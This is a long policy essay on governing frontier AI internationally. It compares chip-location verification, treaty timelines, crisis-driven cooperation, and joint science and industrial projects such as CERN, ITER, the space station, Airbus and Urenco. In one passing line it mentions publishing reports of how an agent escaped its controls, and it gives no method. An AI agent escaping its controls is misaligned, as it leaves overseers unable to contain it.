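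Inspectors can already find the largest data centres from satellite images, chip sales and electricity use, and they are starting to be able to locate chips too. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show where its chips were. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the signal goes out and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. That could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Beijing.

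Establishing what a chip is computing is much harder, and governments cannot yet rely on the tools for it. A coalition could therefore verify a limit on the number of chips in a building sooner than a limit on what developers train there. Human inspectors with access to company records could help verify what a few hundred thousand chips in known buildings are computing, if the host state let them in.

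### How long agreements take

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours each task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months in the most recent data. The table compares the history of six agreements with those two rates.

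| Agreement | Starting point | Signed | In force | Years from start to force | Doublings in that time, at 7 and 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Allied declaration in Moscow, October 1943 | June 1945 | October 1945 | 2.0 | 3 and 6 |
| Intelsat (interim) | US satellite law, August 1962 | August 1964 | August 1964 | 2.0 | 3 and 6 |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's UN speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 | 6 and 11 |
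| CERN | Proposal at a conference in Lausanne, December 1949 | July 1953 | September 1954 | 4.8 | 8 and 14 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's first UN proposal, October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 | 20 and 34 |
| Montreal Protocol | Paper on CFCs and ozone, June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 | 25 and 44 |

Even the fastest of these would be slow compared with AI progress. In two years, the length of tasks agents can handle would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and about 64-fold at the faster one. METR's tasks are mostly software work and the trend may not last, but negotiators should expect the models to change a lot before a treaty takes effect.

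Choosing the starting dates takes some judgement, and the choice matters most for the Montreal Protocol. Governments spent most of the thirteen years before it arguing over whether the danger was real and whether controls were worth the cost. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Serious talks began in December 1986, and countries signed nine months later. If governments already agreed about the danger from AI, nine months would be a better guide than thirteen years. They don't yet, so the September call and the Paris Call probably belong to the earlier period of argument.

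A few countries drafted the agreements that were reached quickly. The United States kept the Intelsat talks small. Four powers drafted most of the UN Charter in 1944, and fifty countries then finished it in nine weeks at San Francisco. The drafters also gave themselves vetoes, which the other countries had little choice but to accept.

Even a small coalition may form slowly if the two main rivals want different things. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. China's leaders could see a freeze on AI while their country is about seven months behind as a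 similar attempt to preserve American dominance.

One of Forethought's research notes proposes starting negotiations much later, when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties. It would probably keep its lead despite the pause. But the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter took two months even with a full draft to start from, so delegates who arrived without one would be unlikely to finish in a month. The note says it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

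### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare three crises to find what made governments act. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, they argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Leicht expects much the same.

After the 2008 financial crash, governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worked because all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the crisis had spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed.

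In 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries in a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher stopped it by buying a web domain. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for handling such an attack.

COVID-19 did far more damage than either, with estimates of 19 to 36 million deaths, but produced the weakest result for its size. Governments argued over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and ended up with a pandemic agreement whose most important parts are missing or not binding.

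These cases show that a crisis can help a coalition form, but that even a huge one may not. They can't show that a crisis is necessary, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose only crises. The table above has some counterexamples. CERN, the IAEA and Intelsat followed no disaster, although the Cold War put pressure on governments. The Montreal Protocol followed a frightening measurement, long before most of the predicted deaths. It would fit the record better to make the weaker claim that governments need vivid evidence that they all believe, and that a disaster is only one way to get it.

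Some AI disasters would also do little to produce agreement. By the criteria of Wilkinson and colleagues, the disaster most likely to produce it would be a financial crash caused by AI trading agents, because it would hit all the major powers and regulators with the right expertise already meet. An engineered pandemic would do much more harm but might not make agreement any more likely, since governments could spend years disputing who made the virus and whether an AI model had helped. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. The Medicare breach did little damage and affected one country, and the response was a proposed national law and some voluntary declarations.

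Whatever the trigger, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft treaties ready, with a fixed core and optional parts to suit the emergency. Existing bodies would enforce them where possible. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added another group of gases to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments wanted it, so once they did, they could adopt it fairly quickly.

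Kigali partly supports the advice. The draft shortened the last stage of the talks, but it sat unused for years because the political will was lacking. A draft AI agreement could also become outdated in that time, because better training methods would make its computing limits too loose. Drafters would do better to leave such numbers blank and settle who can call an emergency meeting, who votes, and what developers must hand over. The United States and China could begin by agreeing which incidents they must report through their incident channel.

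## What international science projects show

An incident channel only requires two governments to exchange messages, but a joint AGI project would require many governments to pay for it, staff it and settle disputes inside it for years. Scientists have run long multinational projects more often than diplomats have, and four of their largest collaborations had a national or private counterpart working on a similar task.

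| Project | Who decides | Who pays | What it has delivered | Delay and cost | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | Member states, with one vote each | Members, according to national income | Discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 | First beams in 2008 instead of 2005; a 2001 review put the machine about 18% over budget | Superconducting Super Collider (US) |
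| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | Seven members, unanimously on the main questions | The EU about 45%, the other six about 9% each, mostly in parts | No fusion yet | Start in 2034 instead of 2016; the latest plan adds €5 billion | National Ignition Facility (US) and private reactors |
| International Space Station | Five partners, by consensus where possible, with NASA in the lead | Each partner pays for its own modules and trades services | A permanent crew since 2000 | Complete in 2011 instead of 1994; the US had spent about $75 billion by 2013, against a plan of $8 billion that left out launches | Tiangong (China) |
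| Human Genome Project | Each funder, for its own laboratories | Mainly the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity | A nearly complete human sequence in 2003 | Two years early and slightly under its $3 billion budget | Celera, an American company |

### Equal votes and unequal bills at CERN

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members pay according to their national income over the previous three years, but each has one vote. CERN's *2026 Annual Contributions* lists Germany's share as CHF 252 million and Estonia's as CHF 2 million.

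In principle, CERN's smaller contributors could decide how the larger contributors' money is spent. CERN's *2024 Annual Contributions* lists 23 member states, and a budget needs the support of two-thirds of those that vote, or 16 if all of them do. The 16 that contributed least in 2024 paid a quarter of the total, so they could have passed a budget against the seven that paid the rest. Under MacAskill's plan for an AGI project, the United States could never lose such a vote.

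Large members do have some protection. After any agreed minimum period, a country can leave a programme at the end of the financial year after it gives notice. The Finance Committee could also recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) to the Council only with the support of states that pay at least 51% of contributions. On the 2024 shares, Germany, Britain and France could together block such a recommendation, though the Council itself decided on the report by a simple majority of states.

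Equal votes are easier to accept because CERN has few secrets. CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes a similar commitment to peaceful use at JINR, an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia. Even so, CERN's founders let any member withhold information for security reasons.

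The LHC's American counterpart was the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 87-kilometre ring under Texas designed for almost three times the LHC's planned collision energy. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. Congress then cancelled it, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. A CERN member that lost interest in the LHC could have withdrawn its own money but couldn't have cancelled the project for the other members.

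The comparison makes CERN look somewhat better than it should. CERN built the LHC in a tunnel it already had, while the Americans started on a new site. CERN also received $531 million from the United States, which was no longer paying for a giant collider of its own. American physicists did very well with a smaller national machine at Fermilab, near Chicago, where they discovered the top quark in 1995.

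The treaty probably made a long project harder to cancel. That is useful for a collider, but members of an AGI project might need to stop a dangerous training run within hours. A structure that keeps a project going when one member changes its mind could also prevent a member with good reason for alarm from stopping it.

### How ITER's parts came not to fit

ITER, in southern France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They wanted their own firms to learn how to build a reactor, so they agreed to contribute mostly finished parts, which is an extreme form of fair return. They also contribute cash, which totalled about €5.4 billion by the end of 2024, according to ITER's accounts (2025).

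The vacuum vessel, the steel ring that will hold the hot fuel, shows how this arrangement can go wrong. South Korea makes four of its nine sectors and Europe makes five. Each member's agency orders its sectors from its own suppliers, and the central ITER Organization then has to weld together parts that it didn't buy.

The edges of some sectors were the wrong shape for welding. Corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the reactor's very cold magnets. ITER had lowered the first section of the reactor into its pit in 2022 and had to lift it out in 2023. In the second half of 2024, Becoulet, one of ITER's senior managers, listed two sectors as repaired, two as under repair and one as about to enter repair. The other four were still in the factory.

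When ITER gets a bad part, it has to negotiate with a member's agency, which then negotiates with its own contractor. A single buyer can withhold payment or find another supplier. A change that helps the whole machine may also raise one member's costs, and ITER set up a reserve fund for such changes only in 2015, after an independent review criticised its management.

ITER's delay had causes besides the parts system. *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2024) lists the pandemic, the difficulty of making things for the first time, and quality problems in design, manufacturing and project culture. Barabaschi, who became ITER's director general in 2022, also said that ITER would have missed its old deadline even without the pandemic and the faulty parts, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*. A single buyer might have received the same bad welds,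 but it would probably have found them sooner and needed fewer people's agreement to repair them.

Under the 2024 plan, ITER will start operating in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and begin using its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. The start is nine years later than previously planned, but the machine will be more complete by then. IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* gives the delays to the two later milestones as three and four years. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, would not give Physics World a total cost, because members contribute so much of the funding as parts. Members therefore can't easily tell whether the project is worth what they are spending on it.

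ITER has done better recently. It lowered another section into the pit in April 2025, three weeks early, and its council said in mid-2026 that the project was operating under the 2024 plan, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

ITER might have run late under national control too. Only one government was in charge of the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, but it still opened years late and cost more than three times its original budget. In 2022 it became the first facility to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. But it also serves the American nuclear weapons programme and does not try to produce steady power.

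Private companies and China may soon provide a better test. As of 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, planned to switch on a reactor much smaller than ITER in 2027, using stronger magnets than ITER's designers had available. China aimed to finish a compact reactor the same year. If either works on time, it will have overtaken ITER despite starting more than a decade later.

MacAskill's AGI project would avoid the worst of ITER's problem because members would contribute money and the project would hire an existing company to build the model. The problem could reappear if governments insisted that their own firms supply the data centres, or that their own laboratories each develop part of the software.

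### A station that neither side could run alone

The partners in the International Space Station also trade in kind, but mostly in whole modules and services. Canada supplied a robotic arm, and Europe covered part of its running costs by flying five cargo ships. The modules connect at docking ports, which are much easier to get right than a weld around a reactor.

Russian engines provide much of the thrust that keeps the International Space Station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of its electricity. This mutual dependence mattered after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In July, the new head of Russia's space agency said Russia would leave the project after 2024, but that same month his agency and NASA agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. An American flew on a Russian rocket in September, and a Russian flew on a SpaceX capsule in October. Russia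 later agreed to stay until 2028.

CERN needed Russia less than the International Space Station did, and ended its cooperation with the country in November 2024. The difference suggests that mutual dependence kept the station's partners together after goodwill had gone. ITER also kept Russia as a member, and received about €25 million in cash from it in 2024.

Depending on Russia for the International Space Station was expensive for the Americans and caused delays. After the space shuttle retired in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets until 2020. NASA's inspector general found that the price of a round trip rose from about $21 million to $86 million. Earlier, the Russian module with the station's first living quarters had arrived more than two years late because the Russian government had not paid for it on time, and the other partners had to wait.

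Foreign partners may also have helped to save the space station. In June 1993 the House came within one vote of cancelling it, and four months later Congress cancelled the Super Collider, a particle accelerator. The United States brought Russia into the station that December, and support in Congress grew. But the station also had contractors in many states, which probably won votes too.

China built its space station, Tiangong, alone. American law has kept NASA from working with China without special approval since 2011. China launched the station's three modules between April 2021 and October 2022, and once its rockets were ready, it didn't have to wait for other countries. But Tiangong has only about a quarter of the mass of the International Space Station, and its designers could learn from decades of other countries' experience. This is a concern for AI coalitions, because shutting a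 capable country out of a joint project did not stop it from building its own.

MacAskill's kill switches and split encryption keys are an attempt to create on purpose the kind of dependence that exists on the space station. They would be easier to remove, since a government might copy a key or replace a chip more quickly than it could replace the station's engines.

### Public and private versions of the human genome

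About twenty laboratories in six countries divided up the work of the Human Genome Project, and their funders coordinated informally, without a treaty or a council of states. This worked partly because DNA sequences are text. A British laboratory and a Japanese one could each read a different chromosome and put the results in the same database without having to make them compatible.

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to release every assembled DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters into the public domain, preferably within 24 hours. The main funders could refuse grants to laboratories that broke the rule. The rule kept laboratories from hoarding data to get ahead of their colleagues and let them see which parts of the genome others had already sequenced.

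Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome within three years for about $300 million. The public project then moved its own deadline from 2005 to 2003, and both announced drafts in June 2000. Celera's speed and low cost are weaker evidence for private companies than they look, because Celera downloaded the public project's data while restricting access to its own. Its work would have cost more without the Bermuda rules, which required the public project to release its data quickly.

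The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. The public project therefore made the results more useful, though Celera's private effort probably sped it up.

The Bermuda rules would be dangerous for frontier models. If a project released a model's weights within a day of training it, every government and criminal group could have a copy before anyone had tested it properly. The rules would suit some other AI work much better, such as methods for testing models or reports of how an agent escaped its controls, though researchers would sometimes need to fix a flaw before publishing it.

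### BLOOM and its successors

AI researchers have also tried international collaboration. In 2021 Hugging Face organised BigScience, a workshop of more than 1,000 volunteers from over 60 countries, to build an open language model. Working groups made most of the decisions, and the French state provided computing time worth about €3 million. The volunteers released the model, BLOOM, in July 2022, about 14 months after they started. It had 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and handled 46 human languages.

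BLOOM was built quickly and cheaply for a project of its size. But a small team at Meta had released a model almost as large two months earlier. In February 2023 Meta published a model with 13 billion parameters that beat GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on most tests. BLOOM, which had roughly followed GPT-3's design, soon looked dated. The volunteers had matched the size of the leading models of 2020, but they had no steady budget to train a competitive successor. Some went on to a narrower project that produced a good open model for writing code in 2023.

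Europe is now trying again with a company in charge. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The consortium gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's public supercomputers for a year, and Domyn has a cluster of 5,760 advanced Nvidia chips (Clubic, 2026, *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*). That is far more computing power than BLOOM had, but the grant lasts only a year, and a leading developer trains new models continuously.

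### What a "CERN for AI" has to spend

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean very different things. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* reports that the head of the German AI Association called for one in 2021 because he worried about dependence on American models. The MAGIC proposal of 2023 drew on CERN in proposing a worldwide monopoly. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared the EU's planned gigafactories to CERN in February 2025.

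*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is one of the more detailed plans. It proposes a single institution under EU law, with some founding members from outside the EU. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, with money from the EU, member countries and companies, but no government has funded it.

By December 2026 European governments had started several smaller or looser projects:

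| Project | Stage in December 2026 | Money | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, a network for AI in science | Pilot since November 2025 | €107 million for the pilot | €600 million for time on gigafactories |
| Gigafactories | Bids closed in November; winners due in early 2027 | Up to €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private | Up to seven sites, the larger ones with at least 100,000 processors each |
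| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Launched on 2 December; work due to start in the second quarter of 2027 | Over €1 billion in resources, including €800 million from companies over five years | 100 million processor-hours a year for five years, if governments confirm them |

EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes RAISE as a virtual institute that the European Commission envisions as a "CERN for AI". But the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* argues that a network cannot do the concentrated work a large training run needs. RAISE's funding may also come late. Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* warned that some projects might not begin until 2028 or 2029.

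Much of the gigafactory money is also uncertain. The Commission is supposed to provide about €5 billion, but its current budget allows it to commit only about €1 billion, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating.

EFAI resembles CERN more closely because it will have its own laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it with the Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* explains that a consortium of states will own a non-profit company, which will hire researchers and choose projects. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, will contribute computing time and engineers as well as money. The founders want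 open science, but they haven't decided how to license the models or their weights. They want to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for scientists, and don't plan to build another chatbot.

EFAI would have 100 million processor-hours a year, roughly 90 times what BLOOM used and enough to keep about 11,400 processors running around the clock. If the processors were all H100s working at the same speed as before, and EFAI spent a full year's hours on one model, it could do about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, 18 times what GPT-4 took in 2022. In practice, EFAI would have to divide the hours among many projects, and it might not find enough processors in one place for a run of that size.

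The comparison is less favorable when measured in money. If an hour on one processor is worth about €2, the public hours are worth €200 million a year, and the companies' contributions add another €160 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly twelve times that total, and costs at the frontier have risen since. That $5 billion was three to four times what all of CERN's members paid in the same year, so a "CERN for AI" with CERN's budget could not have matched OpenAI's spending even in 2024.

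Spending across the sector shows a similar gap. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that large American technology companies planned to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026 alone, about twenty times Europe's total package. The American figure includes computers for ordinary cloud customers, so it overstates spending on frontier AI, but Europe will also spread its money over several years.

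EFAI could still succeed in its aims. A few hundred million euros a year can pay for a lot of good research, and a new method might need less computing power than current ones. But EFAI won't give its seven founders control over frontier models, because nothing in its design applies to American or Chinese developers. CERN itself has turned to a company for AI. Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that CERN agreed in October to build a model for particle physics with Mistral, the French developer, and that neither disclosed a budget.

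Outside Europe, no group of governments appears to have funded a joint frontier laboratory at all.

### Conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks

Three conditions recur in these projects, though not in all of them. Researchers could publish most of their results, so members had little reason to spy on each other. The work was too expensive or difficult for most members to do alone. And the results had little direct military value.

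The need for partners is the least consistent of the three. The United States could probably have sequenced the human genome alone, and China built its own space station. But smaller members always needed partners, and the largest member gained something it valued, such as lower costs, political support at home or, by including Russia, a way to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile states.

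Frontier AI meets these conditions badly:

- **Publishable results:** Developers can share many testing methods and some safety research, but not the weights of a dangerous model.
- **Need for partners:** Norway or Kenya can't build a frontier model alone. The United States can, and China is only months behind.
- **Little military value:** A model that is good at writing software can usually help with cyberattacks too.

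The first and third count against a jointly owned AGI project. Its members would need secrecy from outsiders and perhaps from each other, which CERN never had to manage. A joint institute for testing models and studying safety fits the record of international science projects much better, since few governments can afford enough specialists and most of the methods can be public. It would be closer to CERN than to most proposals that use CERN's name, but it would have no authority over anyone's training runs.

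### The projects that nobody compares AI with

People looking for a model of international cooperation usually choose famous projects that survived, such as CERN, ITER, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. If, hypothetically, governments had proposed a hundred joint projects and only four had worked, a study of those four would make cooperation look easy. Nobody seems to have a full list of proposed projects from which to calculate the real success rate.

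In the 1960s several European countries tried to build a satellite launcher called Europa, with a first stage from Britain, a second from France and a third from Germany. It never put a satellite into orbit. Like ITER, it had trouble making parts from different countries work together, but unlike ITER's members, the governments behind Europa lost patience and cancelled it in 1973.

Physicists finished designing the International Linear Collider in 2013 and hoped that Japan would host it, but no government has agreed to build it. The project meets all three conditions: its results would be public, it would have almost no military value, and no country wants to pay for it alone. The conditions may help a project that governments already want, but they don't seem to make governments want one.

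The choice of national counterparts is biased too. People remember the Super Collider because Congress cancelled it, and a comparison with the Apollo programme would look very different. One government ran Apollo and landed people on the moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

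## What cross-border companies and industrial partnerships show

Apollo was a government programme, but private contractors built most of the rocket and the spacecraft. Companies from several countries have worked together on airliners, chipmaking machines, nuclear fuel and vaccines. These companies are in some ways a closer match for frontier AI than CERN is, because they keep secrets, compete for customers and sometimes make products with military uses.

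| Case | Who owns it | Who decides | Result | What governments can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Public shareholders, with France and Germany at about 11% each and Spain at about 4% | One board and one chief executive | More airliners delivered than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025 | Control its defence work and exports |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML's public shareholders | ASML, with suppliers under contract | The only working machines of their kind on the market | Refuse or withdraw export licences |
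| Urenco | Britain and the Netherlands, a third each; two German utilities, a third | Managers on business, three governments on secrecy and exports | About 30% of the world's uranium enrichment | Veto any transfer of the technology |
| Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine | Two separate companies that split the profits | The companies, under a contract | An authorised vaccine in under nine months | Buy the first doses and restrict exports |
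| FCAS, a combat aircraft | France, Germany and Spain paid for the work | Dassault led the fighter, but could not overrule its partners | Joint fighter cancelled in June 2026 | Leave, as they did |

### Airbus as a partnership and as a company

Aérospatiale of France and a group of German manufacturers founded Airbus Industrie in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers. By 1979 the French and German partners held 37.9% each, British Aerospace 20% and Spain's CASA 4.2%. The partners made the parts, and Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft. The British made the wings, the Germans much of the fuselage and the French the cockpit, and workers in Toulouse assembled the aircraft.

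Each Airbus partner was both an owner and a supplier, which gave it a reason to hide its costs. Suppose British Aerospace sold Airbus a set of wings for $12 million and found a way to cut the cost of making them from $10 million to $8 million. If it told the other partners, they would ask for a lower price, so it was better off keeping quiet. Airbus's managers therefore could not be sure what their own aircraft cost to build.

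The Airbus partnership still did better than a national company that launched an airliner. Dassault, a French fighter manufacturer, introduced the Mercure in the early 1970s, and only one airline bought it. But Airbus also had large government loans, some of which the World Trade Organization later ruled illegal.

The Airbus partners merged because Boeing had grown by buying McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and because Airbus needed billions of euros for the A380, a double-decker for more than 500 passengers. The French, German and Spanish partners combined in 2000 to form EADS. The following year Airbus became a single company, with EADS owning 80% and the British partner 20%.

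The engineering teams took longer to merge. Each A380 has about 530 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring for their sections with an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse used, and design changes did not transfer properly between the two versions. When the sections reached Toulouse, many cables were too short to connect. Deliveries slipped by up to two years, and in 2006 EADS expected the delays to cost it €4.8 billion in profit by 2010.

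Having one owner was not enough to prevent the wiring failure, which came to light five years after the legal merger. The failure was largely a legacy of the partnership, in which nobody in Toulouse could tell Hamburg which software to use. EADS itself had two chief executives, one French and one German, until 2007.

Governments kept some control for longer. In 2012 EADS, now Airbus, tried to merge with BAE Systems, but the deal collapsed after the German government opposed it. The company then ended the pact through which its main shareholders had made decisions among themselves. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Marwan Lahoud* (2015), an Airbus executive told French legislators that France and Germany had kept stakes because of the company's defence work, but that their special relationship with Airbus came from their powers as states and not from their shares. He was probably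 right, since a government with no shares could still stop Airbus from exporting a military aircraft.

### American research in a Dutch machine

Much of the early research behind ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines took place in the United States. In 1997 Intel and other chip companies formed a consortium to fund about $250 million of work at three US national laboratories. The United States no longer had a leading manufacturer to turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon of Japan were the obvious candidates, but American officials were reluctant to help them. They let ASML join in 1999, after it promised to do some of its work and buy some of its parts in the United States.

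ASML designed the whole machine and bought the most difficult parts from specialists such as Zeiss. In 2012 it asked its largest customers to help pay for research. Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised €1.38 billion over five years and paid another €3.85 billion for 23% of the company. Their shares normally carried no votes, so none of them could use its stake to make ASML disadvantage rival chipmakers.

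Nikon and Canon made more of their key parts themselves and worked on the technology in a programme that the Japanese government supported. Nikon had built a trial machine by 2008, but neither company brought one to market. This is some evidence for an international network with one company in charge, but the comparison is imperfect because the Japanese companies had little access to the American research and their customers at home were losing ground. ASML was also slow. Chipmakers began mass production with its machines in about 2019, 22 years after Intel's consortium started.

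ASML built the machine, but governments decide which countries may have it. After the Dutch government stopped the newest machines from going to China, controls spread to older models that use deep ultraviolet light. In 2023 the Dutch government partly withdrew a licence it had granted. The same year, the United States claimed authority over sales of two older models to certain Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in 2024. ASML had lobbied against tighter controls but could not block them, even though it was the world's only supplier of the newest machines.

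### Three governments and one enrichment company

Enriching uranium raises the share of the isotope that power stations can use, and a plant that does this can also make material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each developed gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. In 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo to pool this work in joint companies. Her Majesty's Stationery Office published the treaty's text in *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

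Each country, large or small, had the right to an equal share. The three also agreed not to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government with a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the joint companies first, and could go ahead alone only if they did not accept within four months. This is a milder version of the ban on outside training runs in MacAskill's plan for an AGI project, and governments accepted it for a technology with military uses.

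The treaty separates control of the technology from management of the business. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, decides on secrecy, safeguards, equipment exports and the transfer of information to other countries. Its decisions must be unanimous, and the companies must carry out its directives. According to Urenco's 2022 annual report, the committee also considers changes of ownership but has no role in day-to-day operations. Urenco's managers can sign a contract to supply fuel to a power station on their own, but they need the three governments' approval to license a centrifuge design to Brazil.

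Unanimity works well for protecting secrets, because a secret stays where it is if the governments disagree, but it would work badly in an emergency. If Germany believed that a joint plant in another member's territory was dangerous, both partners would have to agree before the committee could order a halt. An AI project could require unanimity to release a model's weights, but should probably let fewer members stop a training run.

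Urenco has also let others use its technology without sharing the design. Before Urenco could build a plant in New Mexico, the United States had to accept the treaty's conditions in a 1992 agreement. France did the same in 2005 so that its nuclear company, now called Orano, could own half of the business that makes the centrifuges. Orano gets its machines as "black boxes", which it can run without learning how to make them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to let a country use a powerful model on secure computers without giving that country the weights.

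The American national effort did worse. The United States stopped developing its own centrifuges in 1985 and kept using gaseous diffusion, which needs roughly fifty times as much electricity. The company that ran the American plants closed the last of them in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. The old technology and low demand after the Fukushima accident both contributed.

### What Khan took from the Netherlands

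A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around Urenco's controls by working for a subcontractor. The British minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that a Dutch company working for Urenco's Dutch partner had hired Khan in 1972 (Hansard, 1979). The company also briefly lent him to the Almelo plant as a translator. He returned to Pakistan in 1975.

Under the treaty partners' rules, nobody from a fourth country could see confidential information without the Joint Committee's express agreement. But the partners had agreed only on minimum standards, and each government enforced them in its own territory. The Dutch did not ask the committee to clear Khan, tell it that he had left, or report the apparent breach until long afterwards.

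Khan may have seen more than outdated designs. The Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) quoted a secret government report from 1979, which concluded that he could have gathered all of the subcontractor's knowledge of centrifuges. This probably included drawings of the most modern version at the time. The Dutch government published the report in 2005 (Bos working group, *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*, 2005). Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

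The Dutch delay in telling their partners probably mattered too. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had asked for the debate, argued that if Britain had been told earlier, it might have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted inverters, electrical devices that can control a centrifuge's speed. Pakistan had allegedly bought some through a British front company. Britain did not restrict their export until November 1978, three years after Khan left. When Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited so long, Margaret Thatcher replied that she could not discuss the findings of a confidential Dutch report (Hansard, 1980).

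A purely Dutch company might also have hired Khan, so the theft doesn't show that international projects are always less secure. But he translated German documents at Almelo, so a failure by Dutch security exposed German work. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could watch him. If this is true, a government outside the treaty knew more about the breach than two of the treaty's members did.

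Britain and Germany had no right to inspect the Dutch subcontractor themselves. After the theft, the Joint Committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle and asked for regular reports on whether each country was applying them. An AI project would need such checks from the start, for contractors and translators as well as the people who train the models.

### A vaccine in less than nine months

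Pfizer and BioNTech developed a COVID-19 vaccine together without setting up a joint company or waiting for a treaty. BioNTech, a German firm, began work on it in January 2020 but lacked the money and staff to test it on tens of thousands of people. Pfizer, an American company, had both, and the two had worked together on a flu vaccine since 2018. They announced their partnership in March, and Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December.

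BioNTech supplied the basic design of the Covid-19 vaccine, while Pfizer ran most of the large trial and built up much of the manufacturing. Pfizer paid $185 million upfront, partly for BioNTech shares, and covered the development costs until BioNTech could repay its half. They agreed to split the profits equally. BioNTech kept the right to sell the vaccine in Germany and Turkey, and had already given a Chinese company, Fosun, the rights for China. Because they divided the work clearly, neither company had to approve everything the other did.

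The American company Moderna developed a similar vaccine with the US government's National Institutes of Health, and American regulators authorised it a week after Pfizer's. The cross-border contract was therefore not essential for speed, but it let a small German company use factories and trial sites that would have taken it years to build.

Governments had much more influence over who got the doses. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Its contracts kept American-made doses at home during the first months, so Canada and Mexico got theirs from Belgium. In January 2021 the EU began to require permission for vaccine exports. It approved almost all of Pfizer's shipments, but Canada depended on decisions in Brussels for a vaccine that Pfizer also made in Michigan.

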